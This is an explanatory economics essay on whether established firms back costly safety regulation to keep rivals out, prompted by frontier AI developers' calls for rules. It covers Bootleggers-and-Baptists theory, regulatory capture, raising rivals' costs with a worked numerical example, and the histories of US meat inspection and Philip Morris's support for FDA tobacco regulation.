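# Do established firms back stricter safety rules to keep rivals out? The economics, the record and the case of frontier AI

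## Why would a company ask to be regulated?

Companies mostly oppose rules that cost them money, but established firms, which economists call incumbents, have at times supported expensive safety rules for their own industry. They may believe in the rules, and they may also expect an expensive rule to hurt smaller or newer rivals more than it hurts them. The question has come up again with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, because some companies that build them have asked governments for regulation. Critics have accused these companies of wanting to shut out competitors.

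Economists usually explain this with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because every legal bar and liquor store had to close, so the bootleggers had the customers to themselves. In his 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle argued that a good deal of regulation follows this pattern. He added that regulators were content too, since a law that closes every bar and store is easy to administer.

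Yandle came to the idea while working at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body he joined in 1976, where he reviewed rules that other agencies proposed. He expected to save everyone a lot of money by teaching regulators some economics. But many of them already knew the economics, and people from the regulated industries were sometimes afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of the costly rules. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by another economist with government experience, similarly found that companies that generally favour less regulation often resist the removal of a particular rule.

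Yandle's claim in 1983 was loose. He wrote that history is full of episodes that his theory explains best, and that such ventures succeed most often where the public already has a real worry, as it had about drink. His *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, published sixteen years later, made the claim much stricter. It held that durable social regulation (rules on matters such as health, safety and the environment) needs demand from both groups, and that neither moral argument nor campaign money is enough alone. That version is easier to refute, since one lasting rule with no financial backer would count against it. Later statements are more cautious and more believable. In the Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers?*, either group can win without the other, though less often, and the bootleggers have the better odds. According to a review from the Independent Institute, the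 2014 book Yandle wrote with his grandson Adam Smith says only that successful regulation "sometimes requires" a public-spirited partner.

Each side brings what the other lacks. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and they watch whether the authorities enforce the law, which saves the bootleggers the trouble and embarrassment of doing so. The bootleggers bring money and patience, and they read the fine print because their profit depends on it. Yandle's best illustration is that bootleggers want a ban on legal Sunday sales but would never support a ban on Sunday *drinking*. A Baptist might well prefer a ban on drinking, but it would cost the bootleggers their customers.

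Smith and Yandle's book describes four forms the alliance can take, according to the Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists Cause Economic Losses*. The bootleggers may simply borrow the Baptists' language, the two groups may push for the same law with no contact between them, the bootleggers may support Baptist organisations directly, or a politician may bring both into one coalition. An almost literal case comes from Arkansas, where local voters can decide by ballot whether to allow alcohol sales. According to the Cato Institute's *Not So Unlikely Coalitions*, opponents do best to keep the question off the ballot by challenging petition signatures in court. That takes more money than the local churches have, and liquor stores in neighbouring jurisdictions have an interest in providing it because they would lose trade if sales were allowed. A link between a company and a campaign group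 is therefore worth looking for, but the lack of one does not refute Yandle's account, since the two can act without contact. This flexibility also makes the theory rather hard to disprove.

### What an industry wants from the state

Yandle described his theory as a footnote to an older one, which George Stigler set out in 1971 in *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued against the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He accepted that regulation can be forced on an industry, but wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works primarily for its benefit.

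Stigler's argument begins with US quotas on oil imports. By his figures, the quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, while the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that the industry did not ask for the cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers, and every new refiner would claim a share. Firms that can keep newcomers out do not have to share the gain, so he proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. A *barrier to entry* here means a cost or rule that an entrant must bear and that lets established firms earn more than they could if entry were free. Stigler's plainest example is the occupational licence, since practising without one is a crime.

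A democracy may grant such requests even though the public loses more than the industry gains. Each voter loses only a little and would have to spend time finding out about it, so the public's mild opposition goes unheard. The industry stands to gain a great deal and can offer a political party the votes and resources it needs.

Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were good. The data fit these predictions, and his three variables accounted for about half of the variation among states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result is suggestive, but a legislature that cared only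 about its road surfaces would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads. In his second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, over half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust".

This evidence hardly supports Stigler's words "as a rule", and a retrospective in ProMarket cites the sentence containing them as the chief example of his overclaiming. Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, later restated it in less absolute terms. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that a rule may do good on balance and still favour large firms. The US Food and Drug Administration makes companies prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and an established company can afford that proof far more easily than a small innovator can. A cost that falls on every firm can also raise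 an incumbent's profit, and the arithmetic behind this needs separate treatment.

### Seeking a rule, writing it, and capturing the agency

When people say companies "want regulation", they often lump together three activities. A company may seek a rule where none exists, as members of an occupation do when they ask for licensing. It may accept that a law is coming and try to shape its thresholds, exemptions and dates. Or it may try to influence how an agency applies a law already in force.

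A company can do any one of these without the others, and success in one does not guarantee success in the next. The oil industry got the quota programme it wanted, but its largest firms did not control how the rules were written. The smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms carry more weight in politics than they do in a market. Firms may also gain influence over an agency created by a law they never asked for. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision and would lean more and more to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof that the commission served the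 railroads, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it proves only that one interested observer predicted this.

*Regulatory capture* is the usual name for what Olney had in mind, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. Writers disagree on how broadly to define it. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, limits it to firms that subvert the agency regulating them, and excludes cases where the legislature meant to serve those firms from the start. Carpenter and Moss include both. They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, whether in the law itself or in its application. The wider definition is more useful for frontier AI because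 lawmakers are still writing many of the statutes.

To show capture in this sense, a critic must give an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be proved wrong. The critic must also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately acted in a way that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that a firm profits from a rule is not enough, since the profit may be a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Carpenter and Moss also insist that capture comes in degrees. In its weak form, the industry's influence reduces a rule's benefit, but the public is still better off than with no rule.

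Stigler worried about strict rules that shut out newcomers, but an industry can also use its influence to get rules weakened, removed or left unenforced, which saves it the cost of complying. This is called *corrosive capture*, and Carpenter and Moss think that most plausible cases of capture in recent decades are of this kind. One method is preemption, by which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies issued rulings that stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks and federal thrifts. A company that endorses a safety law may therefore be suspected of wanting a law too heavy for its rivals to bear, or of wanting a light law to keep a heavier one away. Evidence for one of these suspicions is often evidence against the other, so critics who raise both should say which provisions they mean.

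### Does a beneficiary prove anything?

Yandle ended his 1999 essay by remarking that once people know the theory, they find bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. He meant this as praise, but it is also the problem with the theory. The economist Roger Noll, quoted by Carpenter and Moss, observed that no one can imagine a regulation that leaves everybody's income unchanged. Someone always gains, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". If gaining from a rule were enough to prove that the winners were behind it, this would be true of every rule, including those the winners had opposed.

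Yandle can fairly reply that his theory does make predictions about the form a rule takes. Someone who cares only about clean air should be happy with any rule that cleans it, and happiest with the cheapest, such as a tax on emissions or a limit that each plant may meet as it likes. An incumbent will prefer a rule that requires a particular technology, especially one it already owns, and that is stricter for new plants than for old ones. Exempting existing plants from a new requirement is known as grandfathering.

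His best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977. It required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive devices that remove sulphur from the smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Utilities could no longer avoid the expense by buying such coal from the western states. Eastern mines kept their market for high-sulphur coal, and their owners and most environmental groups welcomed the law. Concern for air quality explains why Congress wanted a law, but not why it required scrubbers at plants burning low-sulphur coal.

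This is better evidence than a list of winners, but it falls short of proof. One reason is that, as Yandle wrote in his first essay, regulators like simple uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. An agency with no ties to industry might therefore have chosen scrubbers for everyone. Yandle also does not always hold to his test. He counts the logging restrictions that protected the northern spotted owl as a success story, though they were a plain limit on output that raised the price of timber from private land. The theory is best used to look for clues in the details of a rule, by asking which provisions the stated purpose does not need, who gains from them, and whether those who gain asked for them.

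### Safety cases and the companies that would write them

For frontier AI, the details may depend on a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. The regulator sets the goal, and the company has to identify the hazards, say how it controls them, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas with a checklist the regulator decides what safety requires and the company ticks off the items. For example, a developer that claims its model adds no risk of new kinds of cyberattack can offer test results as evidence, but it must also explain why those tests are enough to support the claim. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a badly done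 safety case that rubber-stamps a decision already taken.

Because the standard is a goal, regulators can demand more or less without any change to the law. Someone has to decide which hazards count, how much doubt is tolerable, and how much of the system's life the argument must cover. Feakins and colleagues show that the answers already differ widely. Most safety cases that AI researchers have sketched concentrate on the moment of release and argue that testing has found no dangerous capability. Safety engineers expect the case to begin with design and continue until the system is retired. They note that nobody accepts an aircraft engine merely because test flights did not crash. A statute requiring "a safety case" would fit either reading, so a regulator could move from the first to the second, and add greatly to the work, without an amendment. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework much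 of the AI work follows, suggested making the demands definite by turning accepted arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues reject this because it removes the flexibility that justified using safety cases.

Safety cases would come from *frontier developers*, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the clearest examples, and most discussions also include Meta, xAI and a few Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already refer to safety cases in their safety policies. The usual definition of a frontier model, which Feakins and colleagues adopt, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the group of developers can change while the definition stays the same. Some developers also publish *open-weight models*, whose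 trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting, and the publisher of an open-weight model can't control how or where it is used after release.

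## How can a rule that costs everyone raise an established firm's profit?

Complying with a rule costs a company money, but the company can still end up better off if the rule also raises the price at which it sells. This can happen because rivals cut their output or because a newcomer that would have pushed the price down stays out of the market. Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* when the gain from the higher price exceeds the cost of complying.

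They wrote about antitrust law and its doctrine of predatory pricing, in which a large firm cuts its prices until its rivals give up, then raises prices again. The firm loses money at first, faster than its smaller rivals do, and hopes to earn it back later. Raising rivals' costs avoids these early losses. Rivals with higher costs quickly produce less, so the price can rise at once, even if they stay in the market. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals and cost the firm that wanted it almost nothing. A year later, *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) extended the theory to regulation, arguing that the same conditions apply whether a firm raises its rivals' costs by private means or gets the government to do it.

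### The condition for a gain

In the basic model, one large firm competes with many small rivals that take the market price as given. The large firm sells to the customers they don't supply. If a rule makes the rivals' production more expensive, they supply less at any given price, and the large firm can sell its old quantity for more. The rule raises the large firm's profit if, at that quantity, the price rises by more than the firm's average cost (total cost per unit) does, because the firm then earns a wider margin on the same number of units. The firm can usually increase its profit further by changing its output, so Scheffman and Higgins, in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, call the condition sufficient but not necessary.

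How far the price rises depends on the buyers and on the rivals. Salop and Scheffman's formula, slightly rearranged, is

price rise = m × s / (s + d)

Here m is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and s is the percentage by which rivals expand their output when the price rises by 1%, multiplied by their share of the market. Suppose d is 1, and the rivals have half the market and expand by 2% for a 1% price rise, so that s is also 1. A rule that adds $10 to the rivals' marginal cost then raises the price by $5, and the large firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $5. The price would rise by the full $10 if buyers had no alternative. It would not rise if they would all leave at the slightest increase, and the rule would then only add to the large firm's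 costs.

The price depends on the cost of the most expensive units the market still needs, while a firm's total cost depends on its average cost. A rule can raise the cost of those units by more than it raises any firm's average cost, and Salop and colleagues show that rivals may then gain too. In *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1986) give an example in which the large firm gains even though the price falls, because the rule makes rivals' supply much more sensitive to price. The journal version, Salop and Scheffman (1987), adds that a firm can profit in this way without market power in the usual sense.

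Because so many outcomes are possible, the answer depends on the facts of each case. Scheffman learned this at the US Federal Trade Commission, where he began working on the theory for a case against the eight largest oil companies. As he recalls, the agency alleged that they bought too much crude oil in order to squeeze independent gasoline sellers. In their documents, the companies often worried about the independents and hinted at plans to shut them out. But the independents were growing and gaining market share, partly because the large companies were selling them surplus production. The documents may have shown what the companies wanted, but they weren't evidence that it had happened. Scheffman and Higgins found few credible cases of harm to competition from raising rivals' costs, except where firms had used the government to do it, which is the exception relevant to safety rules.

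### Running costs and fixed costs

A rule can raise the cost of each unit a firm produces, or it can impose a fixed compliance cost, which stays the same however much the firm sells. A per-unit cost can favour large firms, as a case from the American coal industry shows. A large producer allegedly encouraged the miners' union to push up wages across the industry. According to Oliver Williamson's analysis, which Salop and Scheffman cite, the wage contract hurt small producers more because they relied more on labour, while the dominant firms relied more on machinery.

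Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that a firm typically loses if its own running costs rise by as much as its rivals' do. But they show that a firm can gain from a rise in fixed costs, even when it pays as much as its rivals or more, provided the expense keeps at least one of them out of the market. They also point out that the cost of complying with regulation typically does not depend on output. This is probably true of much of the work on a safety case, because arguing that an AI model is safe takes similar effort for a thousand customers as for a million, although monitoring how they use it may take more effort as their number grows.

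A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of producing one more unit, so firms that remain in the market have no reason to change their output, and the price stays the same. The incumbent gains only if the number of firms changes.

### A worked example

Suppose the market price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold, and each unit costs 10 to produce. Firms choose their quantities independently. Each firm increases its output until the margin on an extra unit no longer makes up for the lower price on its other units. Here, that happens when its margin, P − 10, equals its output. With n firms, each sells 90/(n+1) units and earns a profit of (90/(n+1))². All amounts are present values, covering the whole life of the market with later profits discounted.

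| Number of firms | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 2,025 |
| 2 | 40 | 900 |
| 3 | 32.50 | 506.25 |
| 4 | 28 | 324 |

Two incumbents are in the market, and a third firm could enter at a cost of 400. With no rule, it enters because it would earn 506.25, a net gain of 106.25. Each incumbent then earns 506.25 instead of 900. No fourth firm enters, since it would spend 400 to earn 324.

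Now the government requires every firm to spend 150 on compliance. The newcomer would have to spend 550 to earn 506.25, so it stays out. Each incumbent earns 900 − 150 = 750, which is 243.75 more than it earned without the rule. The price rises by 7.50, from 32.50 to 40, while compliance costs each incumbent about 6.67 per unit on the 22.5 units it used to sell. The price rise exceeds the added cost per unit, so Salop and Scheffman's condition holds, and each incumbent gains further by expanding to 30 units.

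A rule costing less than 150 would also have kept the newcomer out, as long as it cost more than the 106.25 the newcomer expected to make. The incumbents would prefer a cost just above 106.25, but they would still gain from a higher one if it stayed below 393.75, the difference between 900 and 506.25. They could gain even if the rule cost them much more than it cost the newcomer. If compliance cost each incumbent 300 and the newcomer only 110, the newcomer would still stay out and each incumbent would earn 600.

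A running cost helps the incumbents less in this market. If the rule added 5 to every firm's cost per unit, the price would rise by only 3.75. The newcomer would still enter, and each incumbent's profit would fall to about 452. A running cost above 10 a unit would keep the newcomer out, but each incumbent would then earn at most 711, compared with almost 794 under the smallest fixed cost that would also keep it out.

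Hviid and Olczak show that the result is quite general. In most standard models of competition among a few firms, each extra competitor reduces the profit per firm by less than the one before. In the table, the third firm's entry reduces each incumbent's profit by 393.75, and a fourth firm's entry would reduce each existing firm's profit by 182.25. The third firm cannot have expected to make more than 182.25, because otherwise a fourth would have found it worthwhile to enter too. A compliance cost of no more than about 182.25 is therefore enough to stop the third firm, and stopping it is worth 393.75 to each incumbent.

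The incumbents pay the same 150 that the newcomer would pay, but they have the advantage of having already spent their entry costs, which they cannot recover by leaving. Suppose the third firm had also entered and spent its 400 before the government acted. It would earn 356.25 by complying and nothing by leaving, so it would stay. The incumbents would each be 150 poorer and would still face the same rivals. Driving the third firm out would take a compliance cost of more than 506.25, which would leave each incumbent worse off than with no rule. Baumol and Willig (1981), in *Fixed Costs, Sunk Costs, Entry Barriers, and Sustainability of Monopoly*, make the general point that sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover when it leaves, are barriers to entry, while fixed costs in themselves are not.

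Newcomers are also easier to beat politically. Salop and colleagues call stopping them a "better buy" than holding back existing rivals, because a firm with less to lose will spend less fighting the rule. In this example, the newcomer would lose 106.25, while the two incumbents together would gain 487.50.

### If the newcomer is exempt

Suppose the legislature keeps the compliance cost of 150 for the incumbents but exempts the newcomer. The newcomer enters and earns 106.25, as it would without the rule. Each incumbent earns 506.25 − 150 = 356.25, which is 150 less than with no rule. The incumbents should now oppose the rule, although their compliance cost is the same as under the version that also covered the newcomer and left them with 750 each.

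A partial exemption can be enough to let the newcomer enter. If lighter duties cost it 100, it still makes 6.25. But an exemption based on size helps a newcomer only if it can compete while staying small enough to qualify. Whether the coverage thresholds in frontier AI laws allow that depends on the details of those laws.

Companies often have to take a position on a bill before they know its final text. If the incumbents care only about expected profit, they should support the bill when they see more than a 38% chance that it will cover the newcomer, because they gain 243.75 if it does and lose 150 if it doesn't. A company may therefore back a bill and later regret it if lawmakers add an exemption. Its reaction to that amendment is stronger evidence of its aims than its early support.

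Salop and colleagues suggested using the theory to rule out explanations. If a rule could not plausibly increase a firm's profit by raising its rivals' costs, profit from exclusion cannot be why the firm supports it. They note that ruling out this motive does not prove that the rule serves the public.

### What the example leaves out

A safety rule can fail to keep a rival out if customers value the added safety. The example assumes that compliance doesn't improve the product, but safety rules are supposed to make products safer. If buyers notice the improvement and will pay 10 more for each unit, three firms earn 625 each before compliance costs. The newcomer can then cover its costs of 550, so it enters, and each incumbent is left with 475, less than it earned with no rule.

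A rule often protects people other than the buyers, in which case demand may not change. The newcomer stays out, and buyers lose about 478 because the price is higher and the quantity smaller. The newcomer loses its 106.25 and the incumbents gain 487.50, so society is about 97 worse off before counting the harm that the rule prevents. If preventing that harm is worth more than about 97, the rule benefits society overall, and the incumbents still profit from it.

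Real incumbents also differ from one another. Suppose one of the two already does most of what the rule requires and can comply for 50, while the other has to spend 450. The newcomer would still have to spend 150, so it stays out. The first incumbent earns 850 and the second only 450, which is less than the second would have earned with no rule and the newcomer competing. The second should therefore oppose a rule that the first supports, so we can't say what "the industry" wants without looking at each company's costs. Those costs also change as the rule becomes stricter.

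Enforcement is uncertain too. A newcomer that expects to pay the 150 only if the regulator catches it will enter if it thinks the chance of being caught is below about 71%. The incumbents would then face the new competition and still pay for compliance, since the regulator can probably watch them more easily. An incumbent that supports a rule to raise its profit therefore has reason to support a well-funded regulator, as does anyone who wants the rule to work.

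Finally, someone has to pay for the lobbying. DasVarma and DeStefano (2022) describe keeping entrants out as a public good among incumbents, because they all benefit no matter who pays, and each is tempted to leave the expense to the others. In the example, the rule is worth 243.75 to each incumbent. If a successful campaign costs 200, either incumbent would pay for it alone if necessary, but would prefer that the other did. If it costs 300, neither will pay alone, and they need a trade association or some other way to share the cost.

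Economists disagree about how much free riding weakens incumbents' efforts to keep rivals out. *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem* (Gilbert and Vives, 1986) found that incumbents acting separately do not spend too little on keeping entrants out, and may even block an entrant when they would all have earned more by letting it in. *Noncooperative Entry Deterrence, Uncertainty, and the Free Rider Problem* (Waldman, 1987) pointed out that such models assumed firms know exactly how much they must spend to succeed. When Waldman added uncertainty, free riding became a serious problem for some kinds of investment but not all. Nobody knows in advance how much lobbying will get a bill passed, so incumbents may well do less of it than their joint profit would justify.

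## Which established firms have backed stricter safety rules, and what did they gain?

Large American companies have supported federal safety laws for meat, cigarettes and toys, and smaller firms in all three industries complained that the laws favoured the largest. It is harder to establish whether the large companies wanted that result. A settlement forced Philip Morris to release a huge number of internal papers, but the evidence for meat is mostly testimony, letters and the trade press, and there is little evidence about the toymaker Mattel beyond what it said and did in public.

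### Meat inspection, 1891 and 1906

The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 is usually traced to *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the Chicago packinghouses, which described diseased animals and poisoned rats going into food. Meat sales fell after the novel came out that year, and Congress passed the Act in June. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big packers sold safe meat and lobbied for the Act, and for a weaker 1891 law, because they wanted a government-enforced cartel. Newman (2024), an economist at the free-market Mises Institute, agrees with Kolko about who benefited, but found in *Playing the Defense* that the packers spent most of their effort reacting to other people's bills.

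In the 1880s the established firms were the local butchers. The newcomers, Armour, Swift and Morris, slaughtered cattle in Chicago and sent the beef east in refrigerated railcars at prices that local slaughterhouses could not match. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traced the 1891 meat inspection law partly to the fears of these slaughterhouses and of the farmers who sold livestock to the Chicago packers. He linked it closely to the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust law, which drew on the same fears.

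The butchers had already tried to use inspection against Chicago. In 1889 they lobbied twenty state legislatures to require that inspectors see an animal alive before anyone in the state could sell its meat. Meat from animals slaughtered in Chicago could not meet such a rule, however clean it was, and Armour challenged it in court. Cafe Hayek's *If Only We Could Be Protected From the Disease of Rent-Seeking* (2016) quotes Libecap, who found no evidence that domestic beef was a major health problem for consumers. This finding weakens the butchers' public case, but it doesn't cover pork. Newman accepts that the Chicago firms, like other producers, sold pork that carried trichinosis, a disease people catch from parasitic worms in undercooked meat.

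Kolko and Libecap therefore described two different uses of inspection. The butchers wanted inspections that would keep Chicago meat out of their states, while the packers came to want inspections that would certify that meat.

The packers backed inspection to protect their exports. Germany and other European countries banned American pork between 1879 and 1881, and American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million a year later. The packers hesitated at first because asking for inspectors might look like admitting that their meat was unsafe. In 1884 their lobbyist proposed voluntary inspection of exports at the packers' expense, while also fighting the creation of a federal bureau to control animal disease. By 1890 they wanted taxpayers to pay for inspection. When a Senate bill required inspection at the port, they got Congress to move it to their Chicago plants and to limit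 the inspection of salted meat to shipments for countries that demanded it. Farrington (1908), the assistant chief of the bureau that enforced the resulting act, called it "a commercial rather than a sanitary measure" in *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection*.

Germany refused to lift its ban because the 1890 act did not cover carcasses, so Congress passed a broader law in 1891. The new law required inspection of export animals before and after slaughter and made inspection available for meat sold between states. An Armour representative later said that the company did not doubt its own meat, but that inspection "acts as a guarantee by the government". J. Ogden Armour wrote in 1906, according to Mises Wire, that the large packers had always favoured inspection, though their lobbying in 1884 and 1890 shows that they had favoured it only on certain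 terms.

The 1891 law gave the packers a free public seal of quality. By Newman's account, the seal let them sell their products for an eighth to a quarter of a cent more, and the bureau spent most of its inspection money on the larger firms. Meat exports, which had fallen to $59 million by 1889, recovered to $114 million by 1900. But inspectors also condemned diseased animals, and the packers had to bear the loss. The big packers were therefore paying to comply with a rule that exempted smaller rivals, who had no inspectors and could still sell diseased animals. Some of the big packers responded by secretly selling condemned meat domestically.

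This explains much of what the packers asked for in 1906. In May, Senator Albert Beveridge got a bill through the Senate that required inspection of all meat sold between states or abroad, let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary rules, and made the packers pay for the inspectors. The packers' allies on the House agriculture committee worked with executives from Swift and Morris to draft a substitute that put the cost back on taxpayers. Cattle raisers also wanted the government to pay, probably because they expected the packers to recover any fee by paying less for cattle. However, The Oregonian (1906) quoted one of their spokesmen as saying that they would "pay any cost" if necessary.

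Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. spoke for the packers at the House hearings. He had no objection to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that smaller firms had "a tremendous advantage" because they had no inspection expenses or losses from condemned animals, and he wanted Congress to end it. He was less keen on the sanitary rules. In extracts published by the Cry Wolf Project, he questioned whether the secretary of agriculture should judge what is sanitary, and warned that federal building requirements might conflict with state, city and insurance rules. The packers thus wanted the law to cover more firms but give the Department of Agriculture less power over their own plants.

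In a letter printed by The Leavenworth Times, President Theodore Roosevelt objected that the substitute would suit the packers, "who object to a thorough inspection", much better than the Senate's version. Supporters of strict inspection had a practical reason to prefer a fee, because it would not depend on Congress voting the money each year. The final law used public money but made the appropriation permanent, at $3 million a year. It also made inspection compulsory for interstate and export meat and gave the department its power over sanitation. The packers got the public funding and the coverage of smaller firms that they wanted, but they lost on who would judge their plants.

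In 1908 some small packers complained to the *Journal of Commerce* that inspectors were condemning cheap meat that was fit to eat. In 1910 the packer George McCarthy said that smaller firms were having to rebuild their plants and buy separate machines for work they had done on one. Newman reports that the number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, while Armour's profits rose from 6% of its net worth to over 9%.

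By Farrington's count, however, federal inspectors worked at 163 establishments in the year before the law and at 708 in the year after, so several hundred plants did obtain inspection. Newman argues that the department could ruin small firms by refusing to send them an inspector. But he relies partly on warnings that a trade paper printed within three months of the law's passage, and the department spent only $2.2 million of the $3 million available in its first full year. One firm may own several plants, and many may have closed after 1907, so both counts could be right. Armour's profits also started from a low point, because *The Jungle* came out in 1906.

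Small butchers could avoid the federal law by selling only within their own state. Farrington's estimates for 1907 imply that the trade slaughtered about three in ten of its cattle, sheep and pigs without federal inspection. The uninspected places were often filthy. When Indiana's board of health visited 327 of them, only 23 met the state's sanitary standards. Farrington wanted more inspection and so had reason to stress such findings, but they make it hard to argue that the sanitary rules served only to raise small firms' costs.

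The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919. The law may have helped, but the First World War had also brought them enormous export orders. Refrigerated trucks then began to move slaughtering closer to the farms, where it was cheaper, and the law could not protect the packers from that competition. By 1929 their share had fallen to 58%.

### Philip Morris and the Food and Drug Administration

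When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, Philip Morris and other manufacturers sued. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour in March 2000. Before the ruling, Philip Morris, the largest of them, had decided to ask Congress to give the FDA much of the authority that the lawsuit challenged.

*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) studies how this happened, using internal papers that the company had to release under a 1998 settlement with state governments. McDaniel and Malone found about 3,000 relevant documents, most from 2000 and 2001.

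The company said it wanted "tough" but "reasonable" regulation. In a white paper of March 2001, it said that the FDA should not be able to eliminate nicotine or make cigarettes taste unappealing, and that manufacturers should be able to go on calling some cigarettes "light". Its internal list of priorities included text-only health warnings covering no more than a quarter of the pack. Philip Morris also wanted to keep a legal protection that the white paper did not mention. Courts had read a 1965 law as blocking some state claims for damages against cigarette companies. When Senate staff drafted a bill that would have removed this protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

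McDaniel and Malone found that Philip Morris's main internal reason for seeking regulation was its reputation. In March 2001 a senior vice president, Steve Parrish, told the board that regulation was part of a larger plan to make the public see the company as a normal, legitimate corporation. The company's polling suggested that this could work. Half of adults viewed the company unfavourably, but the share fell to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought that some law was coming anyway and that a Republican Congress would write a milder one. In a 1998 memo described by Landman, of the watchdog site PR Watch, a company lawyer had already recommended regulation to preserve the principle that adults may choose to accept the risks of smoking.

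What Parrish told the directors is better evidence of Philip Morris's motives than the company's public explanations, because he had less need to pick reasons that would appeal to voters. The company tested several of its public explanations on twelve focus groups, which found business reasons more believable than moral ones, and then used a national poll to help choose its messages.

The internal reasons that McDaniel and Malone report don't include a wish to shut out competitors. One lawyer told a member of Congress that it was "actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", but he meant that their opposition would stop the effort from looking pro-tobacco. Few of the company's internal papers date from after 2001, so they can't show why in 2004 it backed a bill that the main health groups also supported and that differed in many ways from those it had favoured before. A large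 company with good antitrust lawyers would also be unlikely to put a plan to exclude rivals in writing.

Barker (2009), in *Thank You for Regulating*, reports that Philip Morris's rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the 2007 version of the bill because they thought it would put them at a disadvantage. Limits on advertising would make it harder for Reynolds to promote Camel against Marlboro, which smokers already knew. One doctor who studied the industry proposed calling the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act". Barker criticized the bill but was not sure that the rivals were right. Less advertising would probably shrink the whole market, including Philip Morris's part of it, and the 1998 settlement had already taken away most ways of advertising cigarettes. He called the split within the industry a mystery. He also listed the exclusion of new companies among the benefits to Philip Morris,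 but for this he cited Stigler's general theory, not evidence from the company's files.

The law that Congress passed in 2009 was much stricter than the white paper. It banned the word "light", called for large pictorial warnings, and left smokers' right to sue unchanged. But it kept the protection Philip Morris cared about most as a seller of cigarettes, which was that only Congress can ban them or take the nicotine out entirely. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, an article in a medical journal, criticised two other provisions. One stops states from setting their own product standards. The other makes the FDA consider matters such as technical feasibility and the risk of smuggling, which gives companies grounds to challenge any rule in court. Both are closer to corrosive capture than to a barrier against rivals.

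The rules on new products are the part most likely to keep rivals out. A tobacco product that was not on the market by 15 February 2007 needs the FDA's permission, as Midpage's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2016) explains. The maker must show that it is substantially equivalent to a product sold by that date, or submit a full application. Marlboro could stay on sale without either. This is a clear case of grandfathering, but McDaniel and Malone do not list a cut-off date among Philip Morris's requests. Philip Morris brought the court case because it thought the FDA was applying the requirement too widely to its own products, including those where only the label was new.

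Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes when the law passed, and still did ten years later. The law could have kept that share steady by making it harder for rivals to gain ground, but so could the advertising limits already in force. The bigger threat came from e-cigarettes, which the FDA did not regulate under the law until 2016. Juul went on sale in 2015 and led the e-cigarette market within three years. In 2018 Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, paid $12.8 billion for a 35% stake in Juul.

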